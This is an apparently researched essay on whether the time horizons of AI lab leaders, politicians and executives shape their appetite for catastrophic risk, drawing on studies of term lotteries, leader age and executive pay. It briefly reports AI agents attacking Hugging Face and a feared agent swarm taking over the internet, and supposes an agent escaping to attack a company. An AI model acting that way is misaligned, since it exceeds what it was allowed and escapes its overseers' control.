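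Amodei's own change of mind gives a cleaner comparison, because his beliefs changed while his life horizon barely did. He writes that slowing down made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of later ones. In January 2026, according to Semafor, he wanted democracies to move fast enough to outpace autocracies while taking care to avoid catastrophe. By September he wanted them to slow down. His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up its own development and that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm of agents could take over much of the internet.

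Outside pressure may also have influenced the timing. In July, employees of several laboratories had signed a letter, quoted by Reece (2026), stating that society might need "the option to buy time". Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic four days before Amodei's essay, and members of Congress were demanding action. Berkowitz suggests that promising restraint may have been the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on terms set by others. David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down without waiting for the government, and said that otherwise the call was "just another bid for regulatory capture". These explanations do not depend on how long the leaders expect to live.

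### Do hopes for medicine make leaders accept more risk?

A leader of any age who hopes for a longer life has a selfish reason to accept more danger. Of the people in the table, Amodei and Hassabis talk most about medicine, but both supported the slowdown, Amodei despite the urgency he feels.

Even so, his position doesn't prove that hopes for medicine have no effect. He still rejects a general pause, and he cites AI's great benefits as one reason. Without those hopes he might want a longer delay. A person can also want cures for others without accepting extra risk for their own sake. A proper test of the prediction would involve asking the leaders what chance of catastrophe they would accept from AI that cured diseases, and comparing that with what they would accept from AI that made people richer but no healthier.

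Laboratory staff below the leadership do seem willing to accept some danger in the hope of cures. Sun interviewed researchers off the record and found that many believed cures for all diseases, great abundance and lives of leisure would be worth the harm AI might do first. Some also thought there was a chance their technology would kill everyone. But these are her impressions from conversations, and the harm the researchers mostly described was lost jobs, so the interviews don't show that researchers who want to live to 150 accept a higher chance of extinction than those who would be content with 85.

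Sun also met people whose very long horizons gave them no reason to protect humanity. One influential person in AI told her that he cared more about what AI systems would do with each other in a thousand years than about what happens to people next year. She doesn't think this view is common in the laboratories, but it shows that a long horizon encourages caution only if the person wants humans to be part of the future they care about.

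### Do financial deadlines press for speed?

The two largest independent American laboratories faced similar pressure to raise money in 2026 and handled it differently. Altman ruled out listing OpenAI's shares before 2027, explaining that the company had too much to do on safety and on working with other laboratories and governments (Ma, 2026, *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*). According to Berkowitz, Altman thought OpenAI could do this work better as a private company. OpenAI put off the listing even though it still needed cash, and it had already paused some training runs in August.

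This is evidence that a listing date does not force a laboratory to hurry, but companies also postpone listings for commercial reasons. If Altman still has no shares, a delay would cost him less personally than it would most founders. Postponing a listing also does not by itself slow a model's development. It would be a stronger test if an investor demanded a launch that Altman thought unsafe, since he has promised to refuse.

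Anthropic listed as planned in November. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) points out that when Amodei called for a slowdown, Anthropic was preparing its listing, had made a profit for two consecutive quarters and was ahead of its competitors. It was also telling investors that it could eventually compete for $30 trillion of revenue. A chief executive who cared only about the share price would probably not warn prospective shareholders, two months before a listing, that the company should improve its product more slowly.

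But if every laboratory slows down equally, the leader stays ahead, so Amodei's proposal could protect Anthropic's position as well as the public. That explanation fits Musk less well because his laboratory was further behind, though he gave up very little by agreeing on social media with an essay. Amodei also writes that Anthropic has several times given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission.

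The ten-to-twelve-year life of a venture fund probably matters less at these laboratories than at most young companies. Amazon, an early backer of Anthropic, and Microsoft, an early backer of OpenAI, are listed companies that don't have to return shareholders' money by a set date. SoftBank's shareholders can also sell whenever they like. The Standard's *Talk of a bubble is blasphemy against AI* reports that Son's huge bet on OpenAI has lifted SoftBank's share price, which gives SoftBank a financial reason to favour OpenAI's growth. That pressure comes from the size of the investment and would exist without a deadline.

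The record contains no clear case in which a financial deadline made a laboratory launch a dangerous model early. Outsiders rarely see release schedules or what investors say in private, so such cases could exist. Outsiders can see a company's continuous need for money, which it meets partly by staying ahead of its rivals.

### When a rival will go ahead anyway

A young leader has many years to lose in a catastrophe, but those years give him a reason to stop only if stopping makes the catastrophe less likely. The personal value of restraint, measured in years of life, is roughly

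the fall in risk that restraint causes × the years that a catastrophe would take.

Suppose two laboratories are racing and the total risk is 20 per cent. The table shows how one leader's decision to stop would change the years he can expect, leaving aside anything he hopes to gain from AI:

| What the rival does if he stops | Total risk | Leader with 40 years left | Leader with 12 years left |
|---|---|---|---|
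| Stops too, until AI is safer | Falls to 10% | Gains 4 years | Gains 14 months |
| Launches a similar system soon afterwards | Falls to 19.9% | Gains 15 days | Gains 4 days |
| Launches a more dangerous system | Rises to 25% | Loses 2 years | Loses 7 months |

If the rival also stops, the leader with more years left gains much more from stopping, as the age claim predicts. If the rival goes ahead with a similar system, neither leader gains enough from stopping to outweigh the money and influence he would give up. If the rival is more careless, the leader with 40 years left has the stronger selfish reason to keep racing. A leader who expects to live longer can therefore be less willing to stop if he believes his own laboratory is the safest.

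Sun found that many researchers are convinced somebody will build superintelligence whether or not they take part, so it is better to be at the frontier and influence how it happens. Amodei founded Anthropic on the theory that a careful company can pull others towards safer practices, partly by competing with them for staff. Amodei admits that this works best for the leading company, and that being ahead also speeds up the whole field.

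He also argues that American companies should slow down by no more than their lead over China, because Chinese projects that had not slowed would otherwise overtake them. Someone who accepts this may support very little slowing in practice, even if they would in principle prefer much more.

Competition explains the length of past pauses better than life horizons do. In the earlier examples with a 20 per cent risk, a selfish 40-year-old would wait between six and 14 years, whereas Anthropic delayed its pretraining run by at least six weeks. Amodei might reply that he expects much faster progress on safety than these examples assume, but even the year or two he thinks would help is far longer than any laboratory has paused on its own.

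The argument about rivals has an obvious weakness, because each laboratory that continues gives the others a reason to continue, as OpenAI and Anthropic do for each other. Axios reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that "racing forward at all costs seems absurd" once people take the stakes seriously. By agreeing in public on the same day, the four leaders at least made it easier for each to believe that the others would slow down too. Agreeing on a date and a way of checking would help more, since without them each leader still has to guess whether the others will slow down.

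Competition is a better explanation for why laboratories keep going than for why people start them. Musk signed an open letter in 2023 asking for a six-month pause in training the largest models, and founded xAI, now SpaceXAI, the same year. A new laboratory adds a competitor, so its founder must believe that he will be more careful than the others, or want something that only a builder can have, such as influence, money or credit.

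### Beliefs about danger, money and status

The leaders' estimates of the danger are high, so it is hard to argue that they build AI because they think it is safe. Musk has put the chance of catastrophe at 10 to 20 per cent, according to Shontell, a little below Amodei's range. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science (research on making AI systems pursue the goals people intend) at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10 per cent.

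The estimates also do not prove that the leaders are reckless. A selfish 40-year-old would accept up to a 33 per cent risk for AI that immediately added 20 years to everyone's life, so a man in his forties could share Amodei's estimate and still favour going ahead out of self-interest alone. He could also go ahead because he expected to lower the risk. Amodei gives this second reason, and adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

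Money is a plausible motive for the companies. By Quartz's account, Amodei himself treated the trillions of dollars at stake as a "trap" in an essay he published in January. Some of the researchers Sun interviewed wanted a share in AI's profits because they feared that everyone without one would end up in a "permanent underclass". That fear gives a 25-year-old more reason to hurry than a rich 70-year-old, because the younger person would live with the result for longer.

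Money is a less convincing explanation for individual leaders. If it were their main motive, those with the largest stakes should push hardest, yet Altman said he held no shares in OpenAI when it was already one of the fastest laboratories. But a leader without shares still answers to a company that needs investors. Axios reports that critics faulted OpenAI for trying to weaken or defeat proposals in Massachusetts and other states that would have required outside audits of laboratories. That conduct suggests a commercial motive more than Altman's statements about safety do.

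Status may matter more to the founders, who are already rich or could easily become so. Haggstrom guessed earlier in 2026 that glory and ambition drove Amodei more than commerce did, and expected them to push him to "full speed ahead". Amodei's call for a slowdown counts against that expectation, though a person can also win glory by leading an industry to safety. Son is a clearer case, since he says that he has to be number one and that this is his character. His ambition doesn't need old age to explain it, since he was already making career plans of this kind at 19.

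Younger staff typically have most of their lives ahead of them, but concern for status also discourages caution among them. Sun reports that "doomer", a mocking word for people who fear AI catastrophe, is one of the least respected labels in Silicon Valley, and that the stigma steers talented people away from safety work.

### If powerful AI is only a few years away

Forecasts of when powerful AI will arrive have shortened quickly enough to change the argument about age. Hassabis defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. According to 澎湃新闻, he thought in April 2026 that AGI was very likely within five years, and in June that it would take three to five. By October his forecast was two to three years, Kanchwala reports in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*. The latest date he expected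 had moved from 2031 to 2029 in six months. Amodei suggested in January that powerful AI could be two years away.

At that distance, nearly everyone who now decides the pace of AI can expect to see it arrive. These are rough chances of being alive at different dates, from the American death rates for men:

| When AGI arrives | Man aged 41 now | Man aged 69 now |
|---|---|---|
| In 3 years | 99% | 93% |
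| In 10 years | 96% | About 70% |
| In 20 years | 88% | About a third |

If AGI is 20 years away, the older man has a strong selfish reason to speed it up, because bringing it forward by ten years would double his chance of living to see it. If it is three years away, he has much less reason to hurry, because an extra year of safety work would add only about a 3 per cent chance that he dies first. Short forecasts therefore weaken the argument that older leaders will rush because they have no time to wait.

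They don't remove the difference in what the two men would lose, since a catastrophe in three years would still take far more years of life from the younger one. They also don't establish how soon cures would follow AGI. If cures took another ten years, the 69-year-old would have only a little better than an even chance of living to receive them, which could make him the more cautious of the two.

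Short AGI forecasts also make career and financial horizons matter less. A founder who expects AGI in three years can plan to be in charge when it arrives, and so can hope for credit and fear blame. A venture fund with six years left could profit from the launch and also lose everything in a disaster soon afterwards. Short forecasts may also make each month of a lead seem more valuable, which would increase the pressure from rivals on leaders of every age.

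These effects depend on people believing the forecasts. A leader who privately expects AGI in 20 years, whatever Hassabis predicts, faces the older version of the problem, in which the wait is long enough for age to determine who lives to see the result. Everyone else would face it too if progress stalled.

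## Do older or departing politicians take more risks with the future?

A senator of 80 who has just won a six-year term has a short life horizon and a long career horizon, while a senator of 45 who has announced her retirement has the reverse. The two horizons are easier to tell apart among politicians than among laboratory founders, because the law often fixes the date when a politician must leave, and in a few legislatures a lottery has fixed it. Politicians with less time left in office often put less work into the job, especially into slow projects. Studies of politicians' age have conflicting results, and the best-known positions on AI in Washington don't divide neatly by age.

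### Longer and shorter terms

When Argentina returned to democracy in 1983, voters elected the entire lower house at once. Half of its seats normally come up for election every two years, so half of the 254 new members received two-year terms and the rest received four-year terms. A public lottery in January 1984 decided which members got the shorter terms. The Senate held a similar lottery in 2001 for terms of two, four or six years.

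Term lengths were assigned by chance, so members with long terms should otherwise have resembled those with short terms. Ernesto Dal Bó and Martín Rossi (2011) compared their work over the first two years, when all of them were in office. According to J-PAL's *Term Length and the Effort of Politicians in Argentina*, longer terms raised an index of effort by 0.21 standard deviations in the lower house and 0.46 in the Senate. Lower-house members with four-year terms attended 57 per cent of committee meetings and got about 1.4 bills passed, compared with 51 per cent and 0.7 bills for those with shorter terms.

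Campaigning doesn't seem to explain this. Members with short terms had to start fighting for their seats sooner, but senators with six-year terms also worked harder than those with four-year terms, and neither group faced an election in those two years. The effect was also larger in competitive seats. Members in safe seats could expect to stay whatever term they drew, so the lottery mainly changed the time horizon of members who might lose. Dal Bó and Rossi attribute the effect to people working harder on a slow project when they expect to be there for the reward.

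Three American state senates also draw lots after they redraw their districts. Titiunik (2016), in *Drawing Your Senator from a Jar*, compared senators who drew two-year terms with senators who drew four-year terms:

| State and outcome | Two-year terms | Four-year terms |
|---|---|---|
| Texas 1993–95, votes missed | 4.5% | 2.4% |
| Texas 2003, votes missed | 2.9% | 1.1% |
| Arkansas 2003, bills introduced | 21 | 31 |
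| Illinois 2003, votes missed | 11.1% | 10.7% |

In 1993 the Texas senators drew lots for short or long terms almost three months into the session. Before the draw, the two groups missed votes at about the same rate, which suggests they were comparable. In Illinois, where most senators work full-time, term length showed no effect on votes missed or bills introduced, and several of the comparisons in the other two states also showed no effect. In all three states, senators with short terms were no closer to their constituents' views than those with long terms, although frequent elections are supposed to bring them closer.

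The results for heads of government are similar. Twenty-one American states lengthened their governors' terms from two years to four between 1937 and 2008. Cipullo, Franzoni and Klarin (2025), in *Fiscal Policy and Politicians' Term Length*, estimate that this cut state spending by 0.3 to 0.5 per cent of GDP. Most of the cut came from day-to-day spending rather than investment, which fits the idea that governors with more time favour projects with later benefits. But longer terms also attracted better-educated candidates, so some of the change may be due to who ran rather than how long they had in office.

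A legislator can work hard and still pass reckless laws, so effort does not necessarily mean caution. The lotteries are still relevant to AI because rules for frontier laboratories take years to write, test and fix. A member with two years left would do much of that work, but a successor would get the credit.

### Governors who cannot run again

Many American states limit how many terms a governor may serve, so a governor in a final term no longer has to worry about the next election. Besley and Case (1995), in *Does Electoral Accountability Affect Economic Policy Choices?*, treat this as a natural change in how heavily a politician discounts the future. Using data from 1950 to 1986, they found that taxes and spending per person were higher under governors who could not run again. Taxes and spending responded to the limit when the governor was a Democrat, and state incomes then suffered.

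When Besley and Case added data up to the mid-1990s, the effect had faded. Alt, Bueno de Mesquita and Rose (2011) offer an explanation in *Disentangling Accountability and Competence in Elections*. In the early years, most governors who had to leave were in their first term because their states allowed only one. Later, 14 states switched to a two-term limit, so more departing governors had already won re-election. Voters had had a chance to remove the bad governors, and those who remained had four more years of experience.

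Alt and colleagues separated the two influences by comparing three kinds of governor in those 14 states:

| Compared with first-term governors who cannot run again | Spending per head | Taxes per head | Economic growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-term governors who can run again | 5% lower | 4% lower | 0.66 points higher |
| Second-term governors who cannot run again | 4% lower | 3% lower | 0.45 points higher (could be chance) |

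The top row shows the effect of having another election ahead, since both groups had won only one. The bottom row shows the effect of competence, since neither group could run again. The two are about the same size, so a departing veteran performed about as well as a newcomer who hoped to stay. (Lower spending isn't good in itself, but Alt and colleagues use it as a sign of effort because voters tend to punish governors who let it grow quickly.)

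Old politicians are often experienced, which complicates any simple warning about politicians who are about to leave office. If an experienced 78-year-old in a final term handles AI well, that experience may have offset the harm of a short time horizon, so the case doesn't show that short horizons are harmless.

A smaller study, *Legislative behaviour absent re-election incentives* (Titiunik and Feher, 2018), compared Arkansas senators who could run once more with those who could not. A lottery over term lengths, combined with term limits, had decided which group each senator was in. The study found no significant difference between the groups on five measures, including bills passed and votes missed. With only 64 senators, it could rule out very large drops in most kinds of output, but not moderate ones. These senators had also won 88 per cent of the vote on average, so elections may never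 have put much pressure on them.

### What politicians do when they no longer need votes

Environmental policy is a closer parallel to AI than taxes are. It protects people from harm that others cause, and for most of the period studied, only a minority of voters chose a governor because of it. In *How Elections Matter*, List and Sturm (2004) compared the environmental policies of governors who could run again with those of governors who could not, between 1960 and 2000.

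Their model assumes that some voters care about only one issue. Suppose 6 per cent of a state's voters will support only a governor who protects rivers, and 2 per cent will support only one who doesn't. A governor who privately dislikes environmental rules may still adopt them, because doing so gains him a net 4 per cent of the vote. In a final term he no longer needs those votes, so he can follow his own preferences.

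The data fit the model well. In states with large environmental groups, governors' policies became much less green once they could not run again. In states with small groups, their policies became greener. Governors with overwhelming support changed less, as the model predicts, because they had never needed the extra votes.

A short career horizon therefore had no fixed effect on how well governors protected the future. It freed them from voter pressure, so the effect depended on what voters had wanted. If the voters who care most about AI want strict limits, a departing politician who likes the technology may loosen them. One who fears it may finally vote against donors or local employers if they want few restrictions on AI companies. A retiring senator's private opinion of AI would be a better guide to what she will do about it than the date she leaves.

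### Young and old mayors

In *Old and Young Politicians*, Alesina, Cassidy and Troiano (2019) compared what the same Italian city did under mayors of different ages, using data on about 23,000 mayoral terms. Cities that were changing in other ways might have started to prefer younger mayors, so they also looked separately at elections won by five percentage points or less.

Younger and older mayors spent and taxed about the same over a whole term. But younger mayors were more likely to raise capital spending, such as on roads and buildings, just before an election, though only when they could run again. Younger mayors were also more likely to win re-election and to move up to provincial or regional office, but Alesina and colleagues could not establish that the pre-election spending was the reason.

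Ambition explains better than patience or energy why young mayors invest more only before elections. A mayor of 35 may have 30 years of politics ahead, and losing an early election could end that career. VoxEU's *Does a politician's age matter for policy?*, an earlier account of the research, points out that patience cannot explain the timing. Young mayors have more years in which to enjoy a new school, so patience might lead them to invest more all the time. Greater energy can't explain the timing either, because energetic mayors would attract more money from higher levels of government every year.

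Having a long career ahead led mayors to act short-sightedly, as it did the young chief executives who bought and sold businesses to look decisive. A young legislator might do something similar with AI, by announcing a visible measure in an election year and neglecting the dull work of inspecting laboratories. An older colleague who isn't seeking higher office has less reason to. But the mayors changed only the timing of their spending and didn't put their cities in danger, so the study provides little evidence about who would accept a catastrophic risk.

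Younger mayors may also favour different groups than older mayors do. McClean (2023) argues in *Does the Underrepresentation of Young People in Political Institutions Matter* that younger politicians direct more social spending to child welfare for young families, and examines this with data on over 12,000 mayoral candidates in Japan. Spending on children is an investment in the future, but it also benefits young parents now, so younger mayors could favour it without having longer time horizons.

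### Do older leaders start more wars?

War is a better comparison with AI than a road budget is, because a leader who starts a war risks other people's lives for a national gain. Two studies of leaders' age reach opposite conclusions.

*Leader Age, Regime Type, and Violent International Relations* (Horowitz, McDermott and Stam, 2005) examined more than 100,000 pairings of countries between 1875 and 2002. Older leaders were generally more likely to start and to escalate military disputes. The pattern reversed in personalist regimes, where power belongs to one ruler more than to a party or an army.

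Bertoli, Dafoe and Trager (2024), in *Leader age and international conflict*, found that older leaders made conflict much less likely. They used a regression discontinuity design, which compares cases just on either side of a cutoff, in this case winning an election. Suppose a 70-year-old and a 45-year-old run for president. If the older candidate wins with 65 per cent of the vote, voters may have wanted an experienced leader because war already seemed likely. If either wins with 50.2 per cent, rain on polling day could have changed the result. Countries where the older candidate barely won should therefore resemble countries where the older candidate barely lost, including in the threats they face. If the two groups then fight at different rates, the choice of leader is probably the cause.

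I trust the evidence from close elections more, at least for democracies. The older study covers far more countries and years, but it is hard to tell from its data whether old leaders cause disputes or countries in danger choose old leaders. Comparing close elections largely removes that problem, although the older candidate may also have more experience or belong to a different party. The same three researchers had already used this method to study parties in *Is There a War Party?* (2019).

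So the better evidence on war goes against the claim that leaders with fewer years left are more reckless, but it may not apply to AI. Bertoli and colleagues mention research showing that aggression declines with age, particularly in men, and a calmer temperament might do more to prevent a border clash than to stop someone approving a training run. The evidence from close elections also doesn't cover countries without competitive elections, such as China, whose leader, Xi Jinping, is 73.

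### Rulers who know they are ill

A short time horizon most plausibly leads to risk-taking when a ruler has a plan for his country and learns that he may not live to finish it. *When Illness Strikes the Leader* (Post and Robins, 1993) describes such rulers, including the last Shah of Iran. He developed cancer in the 1970s and, by the book's account, hurried his modernisation programme so that he could complete it himself. The haste contributed to the unrest that overthrew him.

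The shah's illness may not explain his rapid spending. The price of oil roughly quadrupled in 1973 and 1974, and a healthy shah might have spent the money just as fast. It is also unclear how soon he understood how serious the illness was, because his doctors were reluctant to use the word cancer.

The French president François Mitterrand's record can easily be read as support for either side. Doctors told him in November 1981, six months after he took office, that he had advanced cancer. Within months his government nationalised major banks and industrial companies, which looks like haste, though he had promised this before the election. He turned to austerity a little over a year later and governed until 1995, which looks like patience.

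Case studies like these can suggest that illness sometimes makes rulers hurry, but they can't show how often. A historian looking for sick rulers who did something dramatic will find some, but will not notice the sick rulers who carried on as before or the healthy ones who were just as rash. The best comparison comes from business, where Aktas and colleagues found that chief executives who stayed on after an illness or a family death invested less than before. That finding may not apply to presidents, who can't return cash to shareholders and may care much more about finishing a life's work.

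### An old Congress that seldom uses AI

When the current US Congress first met in January 2025, the median age was 57.5 in the House and 64.7 in the Senate, according to the Pew Research Center. The average member of Britain's House of Commons was about 50 after the 2024 election, about 15 years younger than a typical US senator.

Even so, senators are generally not old enough to benefit personally from rushing AI. In the earlier example of waiting for safer AI, only people past their mid-seventies would want no delay.

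A more immediate worry is that many older legislators know little about AI. In *An aging Congress attempts to regulate AI without using it*, Otterbein, Solender and Kight (2026) report for Axios that more than two dozen members of Congress and governors said they had never or rarely used AI. They include Roger Wicker, 75, who chairs the Senate Armed Services Committee and answered "Heavens no", and James Risch, 83, who chairs the Foreign Relations Committee. Maxine Waters, 88, couldn't remember whether she had used it.

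The same report has several counterexamples. Senator John Hickenlooper, 74, uses AI "for everything" and couldn't believe that any senator didn't. Bobby Scott, 79, uses it every day, and Don Beyer, 76, went back to university for a master's degree in machine learning. Andy Beshear, the 48-year-old governor of Kentucky, hardly uses it beyond the summaries in Google searches, and House Speaker Mike Johnson, 54, said in late 2025 that he didn't think he had ever used it.

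The three enthusiastic users average 76 years old, and the 11 politicians named in the report as rarely using AI, never using it or being unsure average 72. Reporters pick people to interview and quote, so these averages can't show that older politicians use AI more, but the examples are also poor evidence that age keeps politicians from using it.

Legislators who don't use AI also don't necessarily tolerate its dangers. Those who have never tried a chatbot may underestimate the risk because they don't know how capable the newest models are. But inexperience may also make legislators more hostile to AI. One Republican senator told Axios that it had contributed to a knee-jerk reaction against the technology among several lawmakers. Frank Pallone, 74, the senior Democrat on the House committee that handles much technology law, doesn't think he has ever used AI, and he wants to "rein in this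 dangerous technology". He compared it to heroin, which legislators can regulate without trying it.

Landymore quotes Congressman Sam Liccardo as saying that some of his colleagues are "still trying to spell AI". If he is right, Congress might write bad rules, but they could as easily be too strict as too weak. Training would help members write better rules without changing their tolerance for risk.

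### Do positions on AI sort by age?

In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders, who is 85, and Representative Greg Casar, who is 37, introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. Reason magazine wrote in November that the bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. The bill has not become law. The same month, President Trump, who is 80, called fears that AI could destroy humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press reported.

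The clearest positions among prominent American politicians look like this:

| Politician | Age | Time left in office | Position on AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bernie Sanders, independent senator | 85 | Term ends January 2031 | Ban superintelligence |
| Donald Trump, Republican president | 80 | Must leave in January 2029 | Dismissed fears of extinction, later accepted some guardrails |
| Frank Pallone, Democratic representative | 74 | Two-year terms | Rein in AI |
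| Ted Cruz, Republican senator | 55 | Term ends January 2031 | Pass a law against catastrophic risk |
| Andy Beshear, Democratic governor | 48 | Must leave in December 2027 | Robust regulation |
| Greg Casar, Democratic representative | 37 | Two-year terms | Ban superintelligence |

Age does not predict where these six politicians stand on AI. The oldest and the youngest want the same ban, and the two oldest disagree with each other more than either does with most of the others. Time left in office doesn't predict their positions either, since Trump and Beshear must both leave soon and only Beshear has asked for strong rules. Six famous politicians are not a representative sample, so age could still have a modest effect among other members of Congress.

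Trump fits the claim best, because he is old and cannot run again. But calling a danger a hoax shows how real he thinks the danger is, rather than how much risk he would accept. He also has a reason to move quickly that doesn't depend on his age. WPLG's *Lawmakers pay growing attention to AI risks* (2026) reports that he said the United States must not fall behind China.

His position also shifted within about two months, while his age and remaining time in office barely changed. Reuters reported that by early November he did not mind guardrails as long as they didn't leave the country far behind China. Later that month, according to Bloomberg, he told foreign leaders that he opposed "any form of robust regulation". If time matters in his case, it is more likely because, as Basu's reporting suggests, a president with two years left wants American dominance in AI to be part of his legacy.

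### Party, elections and a better test

Politics explains the partnership between Sanders and Casar better than age does. Sanders helped to found the Congressional Progressive Caucus in 1991, and Casar now chairs it. Both distrust large technology companies for reasons unrelated to how long either man will live. But party does not fully explain positions on AI. Cruz, a Republican, usually favours light regulation, but Landymore reports that Cruz endorsed a law against catastrophic risk after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic.

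The date of the next election may matter too. Every House seat was up for election in November 2026, and Axios notes that polls showed more and more voters turning against AI. A member who demanded strict rules in September might have been responding to the danger, the voters or both. Sanders had less need to please voters because he had four years left in his term.

Votes in Congress could in principle help answer this question, but the best-known vote on AI does not. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. Nearly all senators voted the same way, so the result can't show whether age made a difference. It also gives little evidence that departing politicians take more risks with the future. Thom Tillis, who was 64 and had announced two days earlier that he would not run again, cast the only vote to keep the ban, but at least five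 other senators who had already announced their retirement, including Mitch McConnell, then 83, voted to remove it.

A closer vote would be more useful, as would a list of cosponsors for a bill like the one to ban superintelligence. Researchers could compare older and younger members of the same party who represent similar voters. To study time in office separately from age, they could follow the same members before and after they announce their retirement. They could also compare senators with different election dates, since only a third of the Senate faces voters at each election. Titiunik warns, however, that senators who won their seats in different years may have faced very different political conditions, so they may differ in more than their next election date.

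None of these records would show why a member voted as they did. To find out, researchers would have to ask legislators in confidence what they think the odds are and how much risk they would accept.

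## Which company rules could correct for short horizons?

To correct for a chief executive's short horizon, a company can make their pay depend on what happens after they leave, or give some decisions to people who gain nothing from a fast launch. Good evidence shows that pay changes what executives do. It is much less clear that longer-term pay would make an AI laboratory careful, because the biggest long-term rewards go to whoever wins the race.

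### Shares that executives cannot sell yet

Companies pay executives partly in shares that vest over several years, so executives can sell them only gradually. An executive who is about to sell has a reason to push up this quarter's share price, and cutting research is a quick way to raise profits. Slower vesting lengthens the executive's financial horizon. Shares that vest only after the executive has left also give them a stake in what happens beyond their career horizon.

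It is hard to show that selling shares causes short-sighted decisions, because an executive who privately expects bad news may both sell shares and cut investment. To address this, Edmans, Fang and Lewellen (2016), in *Equity Vesting and Investment*, used the dates when shares were due to vest, which companies had mostly fixed years earlier. Their data cover 26,724 quarters at American companies between 2006 and 2010. When the value of vesting shares was one standard deviation higher, chief executives sold about $140,000 more shares. Investment fell by $1.8 million a year at a company of median size, or about 11 per cent of the average investment rate. Companies were also more likely to issue optimistic profit forecasts in those quarters, and chief executives tended to sell just afterwards.

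The lost investment may have been wasteful, as some of the investment lost when chief executives fell ill in Aktas's study seems to have been. Edmans and colleagues found no other signs of a drive for efficiency, such as lower operating costs. But Edmans (2019), in *The long term consequences of short term incentives*, accepts that it is difficult to prove that such actions destroy long-term value. The link between vesting and investment cuts was generally weaker for younger chief executives, perhaps because they would still be looking for jobs when the damage appeared.

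Flammer and Bansal (2017), in *Does a Long-Term Orientation Create Value?*, studied 808 shareholder votes on whether to tie executives' pay more closely to long-term results. As in the study of close elections between older and younger leaders, they compared proposals that narrowly passed, such as one that got 50.1 per cent at Lucent Technologies in 2005, with proposals that narrowly failed. Narrow approval raised the share price by 1.14 per cent on the day of the vote. Return on assets was 0.9 percentage points higher two to four years later, and research spending rose by about a tenth. The votes did not bind the boards, but long-term pay increased substantially afterwards.

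The companies also took more risks in their research. The share of their patents that were either big hits or flops rose by 2.1 percentage points, and the share that explored technology new to the company rose by 4.7 points. Their ratings for treatment of employees and the environment improved too. At an AI laboratory, the same change in pay might therefore produce both more safety research and more adventurous training runs.

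### Why slower vesting could reward speed

Suppose a chief executive owns a million shares and must choose between a careful plan and a fast one. The fast plan costs more at first, so after a year the shares would be worth $90 instead of $100. Over five years, it has a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe that makes the shares worthless. If there is no catastrophe, it gives the company a 60 per cent chance of winning the race, compared with 30 per cent under the careful plan. The winner's shares will be worth $1,000 and the loser's $100. The executive can expect these amounts on average:

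| When the executive can sell | Careful plan | Fast plan |
|---|---|---|
| After one year | $100 million | $90 million |
| After five years | $370 million | $576 million |
| After five years, with payment capped at $200 a share | $130 million | $144 million |

An executive who can sell their shares after a year does better with the careful plan. If they must wait five years, the fast plan would pay them more at any risk of catastrophe below 42 per cent. Capping the payment lowers that threshold to 19 per cent. A cap might work for newly hired executives, but it would not affect founders who already own their shares.

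Anthropic's finances resemble the example. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a commentary on the company's share prospectus, Mowshowitz (2026) writes that Anthropic's core plan is to use AI to build better AI, and that the company claims it will otherwise lose to its rivals. The Irish Times (2026), in *After Anthropic’s public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?*, expects the company to spend its first years on the stock market asking investors for patience while it burns billions of dollars. Shareholders who are patient for this reason are waiting for Anthropic to win and may not want it to slow down.

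A board could instead pay executives for meeting safety targets. Flammer, Hong and Minor (2019) studied companies that tie executive pay to social and environmental goals, a practice that spread from 12 per cent of the S&P 500 in 2004 to 37 per cent in 2013. Companies that adopted it took a longer-term view and became more valuable. An AI laboratory would find it difficult to choose the right target, because a bonus for having few safety incidents would reward executives both for preventing incidents and for not looking hard for them.

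### Pensions and clawbacks

A company pension is a kind of debt that the company owes its executive. The executive may lose much of it if the company goes bankrupt, but the pension doesn't grow if the company comes to dominate its market. Pensions therefore lengthen the executive's financial horizon without adding a reward for beating competitors.

In the example, a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe would cost an executive with a $50 million pension $5 million on average. The executive can expect an extra $206 million from uncapped shares under the fast plan, so the pension would have to exceed $2 billion to outweigh that gain. If the company capped the share payment, a pension of just over $140 million would be enough. Debt-like pay can therefore make a laboratory's leaders more cautious only if it replaces most of their shares.

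In *Pay Me Later* (2007), Sundaram and Yermack studied pensions at 237 large American companies and found that chief executives with more debt-like pay ran their companies more conservatively, though cautious companies may prefer to pay this way. They also found that pay shifts from shares towards pensions as chief executives get older, which could explain part of the caution Serfling found among older ones. But a pension gives a laboratory's chief executive another reason to race if falling behind would bankrupt the laboratory.

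A clawback lets a company take back pay after it discovers harm, so the executive's financial horizon lasts as long as the company can reclaim the money. American stock exchanges require listed companies to recover bonuses that they overpaid in the previous three years because of accounting errors. A laboratory's board would need to write a broader rule to cover harm such as an AI agent escaping and attacking another company.

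Boards sometimes claw back pay. Wells Fargo's board cancelled or took back about $69 million from its former chief executive, John Stumpf, after it became public that staff had opened accounts without customers' permission. An executive who would lose a lot of money if an incident became public has a strong reason to hide it, so an AI laboratory's clawback rules should punish concealment more heavily than the incident itself. Companies can also hold pay back for several years, which is easier than recovering it from someone who has spent it.

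### Liability, insurance and extinction

No pay rule can penalise anyone after human extinction, because nobody would be left to collect the penalty or pay it. Threatening a larger penalty would not help. In the vesting example, a catastrophe already wipes out the full value of the executive's shares, and the fast plan still pays better.

Smaller disasters leave survivors who can sue, and compulsory insurance can cover damage that the company could not afford to pay for. The fund in the earlier example could earn $14 million from a careful plan, or $20 million from a fast one with a 10 per cent chance of an accident causing $200 million of damage. An insurer would have to charge at least $20 million to cover that risk, making the fast plan a bad investment. If the company cut the accident risk to 2 per cent, the premium could fall to $4 million. The fast plan would then be worth $15.6 million,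 and the fund would choose it.

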